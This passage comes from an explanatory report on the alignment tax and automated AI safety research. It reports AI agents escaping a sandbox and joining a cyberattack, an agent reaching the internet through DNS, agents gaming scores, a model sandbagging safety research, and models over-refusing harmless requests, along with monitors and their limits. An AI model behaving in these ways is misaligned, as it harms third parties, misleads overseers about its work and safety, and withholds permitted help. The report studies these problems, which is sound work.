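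The yield could also fall, because researchers tend to solve the easier problems first and the remaining ones may need more work for each reduction in risk. Checking the results may become harder too. If the yield halves while the pace doubles, the developer has to learn four times as fast, which it could not do even with all its compute.

Old results may stop working too. Methods that depend on reading a model's chain of thought, for example, lose value if later models write less of it down. Gan includes this possibility in a variant of his second equation:

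dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s) − d · (dF/dt) · S

The new term removes part of the existing stock whenever capability advances, and d determines how much. If d is 0.69, half the knowledge a developer has at the start is gone by the end of the takeoff period. Repeating the earlier derivation with this equation gives a stricter requirement:

σ(F) · y(s) = (h′/h + d · S) · dF/dt

The developer now has to replace lost knowledge as well as offset new danger, and the more it depends on past results, the more it has to replace. A developer near the end of the period with h′/h at 5 and S at 4 has enough knowledge to cut the hazard about 55-fold. If half of its knowledge is lost over the period, the term in brackets rises from 5 to about 7.8, so it needs to learn more than 50% faster than if its knowledge had lasted. A yield that only kept up with the pace would no longer keep the tax from rising, because S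 has to grow.

Safety and capabilities research are also hard to tell apart. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says most research will probably be a mixture of the two. Gan's papers test a case in which a fifth of safety compute also advances capability. In that case, a developer that raised its safety share from 5% to 50% would speed up its own capability research by about 8%, which would slightly increase its alignment tax. Competition could have a similar effect, since rivals may respond to better safety research by racing faster.

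### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured the yield of safety research in units of hazard. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves on a test, but they have no agreed way to turn an improvement on that test into a lower monthly chance of losing control of AI. The catastrophe has never happened, so there are no past cases to compare with either. Both the size of the yield and how fast it changes are therefore assumptions in Gan's scenario.

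He works out the size from an example by the AI Futures Project. The group supposes that a full-speed takeoff would last a year and a half and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. In its example, a system of independent risk assessments and government limits could reduce that chance to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

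Gan treats the second figure as the result of a 12-month pause in capability work at the start of the takeoff period. During the pause, safety research continues at its usual share and compute stops growing. Afterwards, the developer follows its original path. He calculates that a yield of 0.086 a month would bring the risk down to 40%. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386 over the takeoff period. A year of learning at that yield multiplies the hazard by 0.356, which leaves 0.493. Waiting with the initial model adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40%.

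The regime in the group's example would provide time for safety research, but it would also encourage companies to withdraw misaligned models, choose safer designs even when they cost more, and spend more on monitoring. Gan credits the whole reduction in risk to the extra year of safety research, which probably makes that research look more productive than the group's figures imply.

The yield is also sensitive to the initial guess about how far the risk would fall. If the group had guessed that it would fall to 60%, the same calculation would give a yield of about 0.037 a month, less than half of Gan's figure. A guess of 20% would give about 0.157, nearly twice Gan's figure.

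## Whether measured alignment taxes have fallen

Nobody has measured the required safety share at an AI company. The evidence covers each form of the tax separately: lost performance, extra cost and delay. It shows that researchers can make a particular safeguard much cheaper within about a year, but not that the newest systems have become cheaper to make safe. In 2026, OpenAI twice had to halt training of its most capable models to improve their safeguards.

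### Lost performance

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports the best-known early measurement, from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI paid people to rank a model's answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model would score highly. This made GPT-3 better at following instructions but worse on several standard tests. When testers showed the largest model a few worked examples first, its score fell from 69.75 to 51.95 on SQuADv2, a reading-comprehension test, and from 35.27 to 27.78 on DROP, which asks for simple reasoning about a passage.

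OpenAI recovered most of these losses by mixing some of the original pre-training into the feedback stage. With worked examples in the prompt, the SQuADv2 score rose back to 69.93 and the DROP score to 33.34. Without worked examples, the DROP score had fallen from 27.53 to 13.08, and the mixing raised it only to 15.23. The finished model's tax on DROP was therefore about 5% of the original score with worked examples and about 45% without them.

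Later studies look at reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) briefly trained three openly available reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a brief, fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long chains of reasoning. The table shows each model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and, in brackets, the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

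| Model | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% (60.4%) | 35.4% (0.8%) | 51.5% (30.8%) |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% (50.7%) | 40.4% (6.3%) | 54.6% (42.1%) |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% (29.5%) | 34.9% (1.2%) | 41.4% (30.5%) |

DirectRefusal improved safety far more but also reduced accuracy far more. Across GPQA and two mathematics tests, it cut the average accuracy of s1.1-32B from 63.4% to 32.5%. The ordinary model from which s1.1-32B was built scored 40.8%, so ten minutes of safety training removed more accuracy than reasoning training had added. LIMO32B had the worst trade-off, since with SafeChain it lost eight points of accuracy and became slightly more harmful.

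DeepSeek32B lost only one point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suspected this was because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled DeepSeek32B's own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applies this idea by rewriting existing safety examples to match the style of the model being trained. Compared with plain fine-tuning, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for DirectRefusal and by 21.2% for another dataset, without making the models less safe. The further the examples were from a model's own style, the more reasoning ability it lost. Much of the tax Huang and colleagues measured therefore seems to have come from a crude training method.

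Researchers have since tried to remove the remaining alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies still left a slight loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) aims for no loss by training on moderately difficult examples with verifiable rewards.

A developer can also act earlier in training. *Alignment Pretraining* adds synthetic documents to the pre-training data, with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports that the tax disappeared between two generations of similarly sized models in Alibaba's open Qwen family. It attributes this to better training data, but notes that other parts of the training recipe changed too.

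The Qwen result comes closest to showing that newer models have a lower alignment tax than older ones, but the models compared have about three to eight billion parameters, well below the frontier. The reasoning models in Huang's study have 32 billion parameters and were not at the frontier either. To measure the tax there, a company would have to publish its best model's scores with and without safety training for each generation, and no such series exists. These studies also don't isolate the contribution of AI labour. The gains they report come from better data and training methods, which people could have devised without an automated alignment researcher.

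Models also lose performance when they refuse legitimate requests, and this loss doesn't seem to disappear as models grow. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models' cultural knowledge of 16 countries. Models trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. The paper defines the tax as the difference, 11.5 points. Among 17 models of known size, larger ones did not have a reliably higher or lower tax. In two model families, the tax rose with each further stage of post-training. Some models refused questions even though their internal probabilities matched the answers people gave, so they had the knowledge but withheld it from users.

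### Running cost

Alignment training itself once took little compute compared with pretraining. Training the largest InstructGPT model with human feedback took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. This figure excludes failed experiments and the pay of about 40 contractors. No comparable series exists for later frontier models.

The evidence of falling taxes is better for safeguards that run whenever someone uses a model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are AI models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported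 roughly 1% extra compute and a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the old system with three newer ones. The table sets the old system's extra compute at 100.

| System | Extra compute | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.038% |
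| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% |

3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%, so the figures are consistent with a large fall in compute. The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but in the table the earlier generation refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it.

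Most of the reduction in computation came from running the full classifier less often. In the final system, a simple detector called a linear probe checks the numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer, and passes only about 5.5% of conversations to the full classifier. The probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per word or word fragment, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

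This was a real fall for a model in commercial use, since Anthropic tested the system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending in January 2026. The 1% figure is for traffic to an older model, Claude Opus 4.0. AI contributed mainly as a component of the system, with a newer, more efficient Claude model serving as the expensive classifier. That change and engineering improvements together cut the classifier's cost threefold. The paper credits the design and development to named people. The best evidence of AI doing the research is a low-cost training fix that automated researchers found for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8.

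The next safeguard for more capable systems again required a lot of compute. In August 2026, OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) The monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), they use roughly 20% as much compute as the activity they monitor.

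That is almost as high as the tax from Anthropic's first classifiers, even though OpenAI's monitors also start with lightweight detectors and run heavier ones only when needed. The two figures don't show a trend, because they come from different companies and concern different dangers. But they illustrate how the tax can fall for an old danger and still be high for a new one. Screening for questions about weapons became efficient, while agents that could break into computer systems needed a new safeguard that nobody had yet had a year to make efficient.

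### Delay

OpenAI's improvement from nine months to three months came in the GPT-3 era, and no company has published a comparable series since. The delays in 2026 occurred instead because models had become good enough at hacking to be dangerous during testing.

In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running untested software. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. After discovering the attack on 20 July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each kind of work before restarting it. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

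OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research," but gave no cost figure. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date as 28 August, more than five weeks after the company discovered the attack. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources towards safety.

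OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, for a related reason. On 7 August the company announced that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, and it slowed the release while it built safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. If so, there is no earlier public case to compare it with.

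The new controls soon failed. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send queries to a public chatbot during an information-search task. It used DNS, the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI paused training again and resumed it on 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the earlier improvements had been insufficient.

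AI labour contributed to the second repair. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents used the same skill that made them dangerous to find previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it restarted training. They probably shortened the pause, but OpenAI has not published an estimate of how long people would have needed to do the same work.

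Some of this delay came from earlier neglect. Before July, OpenAI monitored only the activities it considered riskiest, so it had to build in a few weeks what it could have built gradually. Future models may benefit from that work without another pause, but OpenAI expects the models after Astra to "demand more of us." Two pauses at one company are too little evidence to tell which effect will be stronger.

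In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. It released a safer version in June, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager who called that release "deliberately more conservative." But in August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The length of a frontier model's delay may therefore depend as much on the developer's earlier choices as on the model's abilities.

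### When safety work improves the product

InstructGPT is still the clearest case of a negative tax. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only the information provided, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The guide *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* calls RLHF the most prominent example of alignment research that also improved capabilities.

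But training InstructGPT to do what customers wanted did little to stop it from obeying harmful requests. When users asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did.

Astra may be a more recent case. In tests that gave models a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. Businesses should value an agent that stays within its permissions. But Astra's other safeguards make it less useful for some legitimate work. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, which security teams also use to find and repair flaws. The company also warned that monitors might interrupt long tasks that have nothing to do with security. OpenAI has not measured the net effect, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra's tax is positive or negative.

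People also tend to stop counting negative alignment taxes. Once a safety method makes a product better, every developer adopts it and it becomes part of ordinary training, as RLHF did. People then use "alignment tax" mostly for the work that customers won't pay for, so a long list of past successes is weak evidence that the remaining problems will also have low alignment taxes.

### Why scheming could cost more

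Most of these studies measure the alignment tax of correcting a failure that researchers already know how to recognise. The researchers can count harmful answers, wrong refusals and attempts to leave a sandbox, change the training, and count again. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that working on current models in this way does not directly address problems that arise only when aligning superhuman systems.

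Even for visible failures, checking can take more computing time than correcting. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* measured how much training it takes to correct one kind of failure in one family of models. For models with three billion parameters or more, evaluation took 45–71% of the computing time. The paper's measure of the alignment burden excludes both evaluation and the search for failures to correct.

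Verifying a stricter safety target takes many more test questions. Huang and colleagues asked each model 1,000 harmful questions. If a model had answered all of them safely, we could have concluded with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 0.3%. Showing a rate below one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million safe answers in a row.

Scheming is harder still, because more tests of the same kind may not help. A scheming model that could recognise a test would behave well in all three million. Astra's perfect score in OpenAI's tests could mean that it has no inclination to attack anything, or that it recognised it was being tested. To tell these apart, researchers might need to understand the model's internal workings or catch it misbehaving when it believes nobody is watching, and no one has established how much either would add to the alignment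 tax.

Correcting the problem might take few resources once someone has found it. But a developer could devote 1% of its compute to a defence against scheming, see no loss of performance, and still not know whether the defence had worked.

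## What automated safety researchers have achieved

People devised most of the safeguards whose alignment taxes have fallen so far. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did the safety research, from proposing ideas to running experiments. Both studies used problems with a numerical score, so the agents could quickly tell whether an idea had worked. The agents outscored human researchers both times, though neither comparison was on equal terms. One of the first study's methods made no measurable difference when Anthropic tried it on a commercial model.

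### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become smarter than people, people will have to train them using judgements that are sometimes wrong. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model train a stronger one, which is known as weak-to-strong supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported an experiment with two open Qwen models. The teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, marked which reply it rated better in each pair of chatbot replies. The student, with 4 billion, had to learn from those marks, some of which were wrong, to pick the better reply.

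The study's measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and the student's best score is 80%. If the student reaches 65% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct labels.

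Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with a closed environment for running code, a forum for sharing results with the others, and a server that scored its attempts. The researchers withheld the correct labels and prescribed no procedure. Within five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method reached 0.97. Computing and AI use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

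The researchers' week may have cost about as much as the agents' work, though the agents got much further. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its August study, their time would cost $16,800, not counting their computing bill. Neither effort's cost includes the work people did to build the problem, such as removing patterns in the data that would have let an agent score well without solving it.

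The agents also did better when the researchers gave each one a different, vague starting point, such as looking inside the student model or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score, according to Anthropic. More detailed guidance hurt performance, as agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents that could first test an idea in a small experiment and drop it if it failed.

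One of their methods, which scored 0.78, combines the teacher's labels with the student model's own choices from before training. The student chooses the better of two replies several times, with different wordings and with the replies in both orders. The method then estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of examples, based on signs such as the teacher's confidence and the consistency of the student's choices. Finally, it combines the teacher's labels and the student's choices using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

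Suppose the student's choices imply an 80% chance that reply A is better. The teacher prefers B, but it is right only 60% of the time on examples of this kind. The chance that A is better is then

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73

The student trains on this 73% instead of the teacher's verdict for B. The method then repeats the calculation using the student's predictions after training in place of its initial ones.

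The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked, so they tuned their methods on the same test that produced the final score. Anthropic got a fairer measure by applying two of the leading methods to other problems, judging maths answers and computer code. The best one reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, still double the human result. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It depended on the student's judgement before training, which was much weaker for code.

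Anthropic then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its production training systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The technical report identifies the method as the Bayesian one that had scored 0.78, although Anthropic's announcement describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how the 0.97 method would do at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the model's prior opinions badly, because they asked only for a one-letter choice between two replies. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the specific models and data the agents worked on.

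### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a proxy for a future problem. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten failures that researchers can already measure. These include deception, privacy violations, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task as intended). For each failure, the agents had to retrain a small open model, with between two and seven billion parameters, that clearly showed it.

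Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. In each round, a copy chose a training method, described it in a short paper, and then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. Writing the paper first prevented the agent from adjusting its reasoning to suit the result. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying a stronger model's answers, and another copy of Claude checked their code for violations. A method also failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

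Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of benchmarks, so one weak result sharply lowers the overall score. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies it closed about 8% on the third.

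Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the ten problems, of which sycophancy was the hardest. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs. The model they worked on, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, answered plain questions correctly but contradicted those answers under pressure, for example when a user offered a tip for the answer they wanted. In one run, the winning method trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to the plain question. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true, so the model learned to correct false claims without contradicting everything.

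The gains extended beyond the benchmarks the agents tuned on. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the original model in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and rates the result.

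These wider gains depended on having several benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two others it closed only 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%, respectively. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark of harmful requests, and their gains did not carry over to other tests either. The usefulness of the agents' methods therefore depended largely on which benchmarks people chose.

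Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. In Petri audits, the original model scored 7.5 for deception on a scale where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so it is unclear whether raising benchmark scores further brings little benefit or the audit was too small to detect the benefit.

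### The comparison with 28 researchers

In the August study, 28 human safety researchers also proposed methods. Each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Even if five agents worked for all of that time at about $4 an hour each, the AI would cost under $130, excluding chips, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

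But the human researchers had only one attempt at each idea, so they could not train a model, see where the method fell short and try again. The agents scored about 150 methods for each failure, and the best of 150 noisy results is partly due to luck. Any idea that failed the check on general abilities scored zero, and on three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have passed with a small adjustment.

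On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the two figures are calculated differently. The human figure is an average over proposals from six researchers, while the agents' figure counts only the best method from each run. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60–70%. That proposal used the same basic approach as the agents' winning method, which was to train the model to give the same answer with and without pressure.

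Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas helped the agents. The 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea reached similar scores to another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But both groups could draw on decades of published work, and they mostly refined it. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a known technique. The agents were mainly better at trying many versions of existing ideas quickly. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods further.

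### What the fixes cost the models

All ten reported fixes lowered the model's score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the check on general abilities because it used only 200 prompts and could not reliably detect a fall smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if harmless fixes were equally likely to raise or lower the score, all ten would lower it only about once in a thousand times. The ten results are not fully independent, however, because some of the fixes started from the same model. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight cases and maths scores in seven, though the fix for reward hacking lowered the maths score by ten points.

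The agents' fixes for these small models therefore probably had a noticeable alignment tax, and the study's check was too coarse to reject them for it. A developer might still gladly give up some instruction-following for a large fall in deception, and more search might have found a method with a lower tax. But the study measured the fixes' benefit much more precisely than their tax.

A larger experiment shows the trade-off more clearly. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. This time Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. On the smaller model, the best permitted method scored 22 on a combined measure of the gap closed, where 100 would be perfect. Another method scored 48 and did better on nine of the ten behaviours,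 but it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections on that model.

On the larger model, 12 rejected methods outscored the winner, but all of them made the model refuse too much. The four highest-scoring methods also made it somewhat worse at school-level maths. Fixing one kind of harm rarely made another much worse, so the main conflict was between overall safety and usefulness. On the smaller model, the agents could have roughly doubled the measured safety gain by accepting a higher alignment tax. The rule on refusals prevented this, but a loss in an ability that nobody had thought to measure would have gone undetected.

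### A weaker Claude works on a stronger one

In most of these experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they worked on. The plan for automated alignment requires agents to align models more capable than themselves, so Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to fix. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 158. The early version had received some initial training with alignment-related examples, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

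Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It had to address all ten failures together, without making the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets.

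This is the most direct evidence so far that AI labour could reduce two parts of the alignment tax, development cost and delay. An agent came close to Anthropic's own result in less than three days. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. But Sonnet 5 picked its solution using the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, while the released model's training also had to cover behaviour outside the ten failures. The efficiency figure also excludes the roughly 50 attempts it took to find the winning solution.

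A two-point difference on the index is also small, which suits a plan that relies on small steps but doesn't show how well Sonnet 5 would do with a much stronger successor. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If the failures came back, the developer would need an audit good enough to detect them and would then have to repair the model again.

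### Gaming the score and holding back

In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. None of the researchers in the April study had predicted how the agents would do this, and the agents found new ways after the researchers patched their tests. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified those entries. In the August study, a monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 transcripts (2.4%). One flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the flagged methods was reported as a result.

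The 2.4% figure includes only the cases the monitor caught, and the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as most of the agents. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because the agents' intentions still tended to show in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder could do more damage, since a false safety result might mislead the developer about the next model.

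An agent could also sandbag, or deliberately do safety research badly. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI has disclosed catching GPT-6 Astra sandbagging on safety research tasks. If a model sandbagged only on safety work, it would raise the productivity of capability research more than the safety yield, and the required safety share would rise. A broad benchmark of safety research skills would help developers notice a model that did unexpectedly badly, but frmsaul reports that only narrower ones exist, covering skills such as auditing a model for hidden problems.

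### Results from other groups

No other company has published anything as extensive as Anthropic's two studies. When OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, it gave no separate results for safety research. Its figures for research as a whole suggest that the intern still needs human supervision. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once.

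Google DeepMind has automated smaller pieces of the work. Shah and Farquhar describe agents that compare a model's behaviour before and after a safety technique is applied and quickly report the changes to researchers. Several of the company's alignment projects have already used them. Another tool, Gram, searches for situations in which a model sabotages its user's work, then helps isolate the cause. Such tools could save researchers a lot of time on each experiment, but Shah and Farquhar do not say how much.

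A small independent experiment with a different agent reproduced part of Anthropic's result and also the problem of refusals. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol 12 hours and one chip to restore the safety training of a version of Google's Gemma 4 in which it had been deliberately undone. The table shows the results on questions the agent had not used for tuning.

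| Version of Gemma 4 | Helped with harmful requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Google's official release | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| With safety training undone | 70.9% | 0% |
| After the agent's repair | 0.2% | 7.2% |

The repaired model gave less harmful help than Google's own release but refused about three times as many harmless requests. Skye and Eam had allowed such refusals to rise by at most five percentage points. The agent's solution stayed within that limit on the questions it tuned on but exceeded it on new ones. As with the instruction-following scores in the August study, the safety gain carried over to new questions, but the alignment tax was larger there than in the agent's own tests.

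Agents have had more trouble with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) checked the code and reasoning behind agents' interpretability research as well as their written reports. The agents' work failed the check for sufficient justification 23.3% of the time and often lacked tests of statistical significance. In one replication task, the measure named in an agent's report did not match the one in its code, which someone reading only the report would have had no reason to suspect.

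An agent can now choose and run the usual techniques for examining a model's internals, but the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools of this kind do not clearly help agents. This gap is serious because catching a scheming model may depend on understanding its internals.

### Problems without a score

*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates empirical from conceptual research, as Carlsmith does, and adds a third category for making a particular system more aligned. Anthropic's agents ran experiments and improved particular models. People had already done the conceptual work when they decided which failures mattered and which benchmarks measured them.

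*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents doing some of that earlier work, the creation of new benchmarks. It found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that human ideas gave their agents no advantage, because agents can find their own ways to improve a good metric but still need people's help to choose one. *Aligning Autoresearch* also tested whether agents could locate cheating in automated research. They could not do so well enough, so developers can't yet leave the supervision of AI researchers entirely to other AI researchers.

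The agents also benefited from short experiments. When each training run takes half an hour, one chip can test at most 96 ideas in 48 hours. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked on a task for two days, the same chip can test only one idea in that time. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will work, so that agents use computing time on the most promising ones.

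Some failures are so new or rare that nobody has built a benchmark for them, so agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting such failures from a model's training and the behaviour of its predecessors. That might work for a failure that grows gradually from one generation to the next, but it would be less useful for one that first appears in a model capable of hiding it.

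Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a general solution could help with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear test of success. If a weak teacher could reliably train a stronger model, people could use their imperfect judgements to train agents to evaluate fuzzy tasks. The results on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 show that the agents' methods are not yet general enough for this. For now, people have to judge the fuzzy parts of the agents' research themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes on those parts could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

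## Why safety research is hard to check

Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine the results of many experiments into one judgement of how dangerous it is. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, call this judgement an overall safety assessment and examine how it could go wrong without anyone noticing.

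Automated alignment could fail in two familiar ways. A scheming model could sabotage the research, or the researchers could find no way to align the next model. A less familiar failure is an error in the safety assessment that nobody notices. A developer that knows it has no solution can hold the model back, but one that relies on a flawed assessment releases a dangerous model believing it is safe.

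### How errors survive without sabotage

Assessors have to estimate the probability that the next model is scheming. Their estimates also have to be calibrated, so that if they give many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of those models is scheming. If the next model will do safety research too, the assessors must also estimate how well people will be able to judge that research.

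Making these estimates involves fuzzy tasks, some of which are easy to supervise. For example, few people could write down exact rules for recognising a bus in a photograph, but almost anyone can tell whether an answer is right. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Asking more people doesn't solve this if they all tend to make the same mistake.

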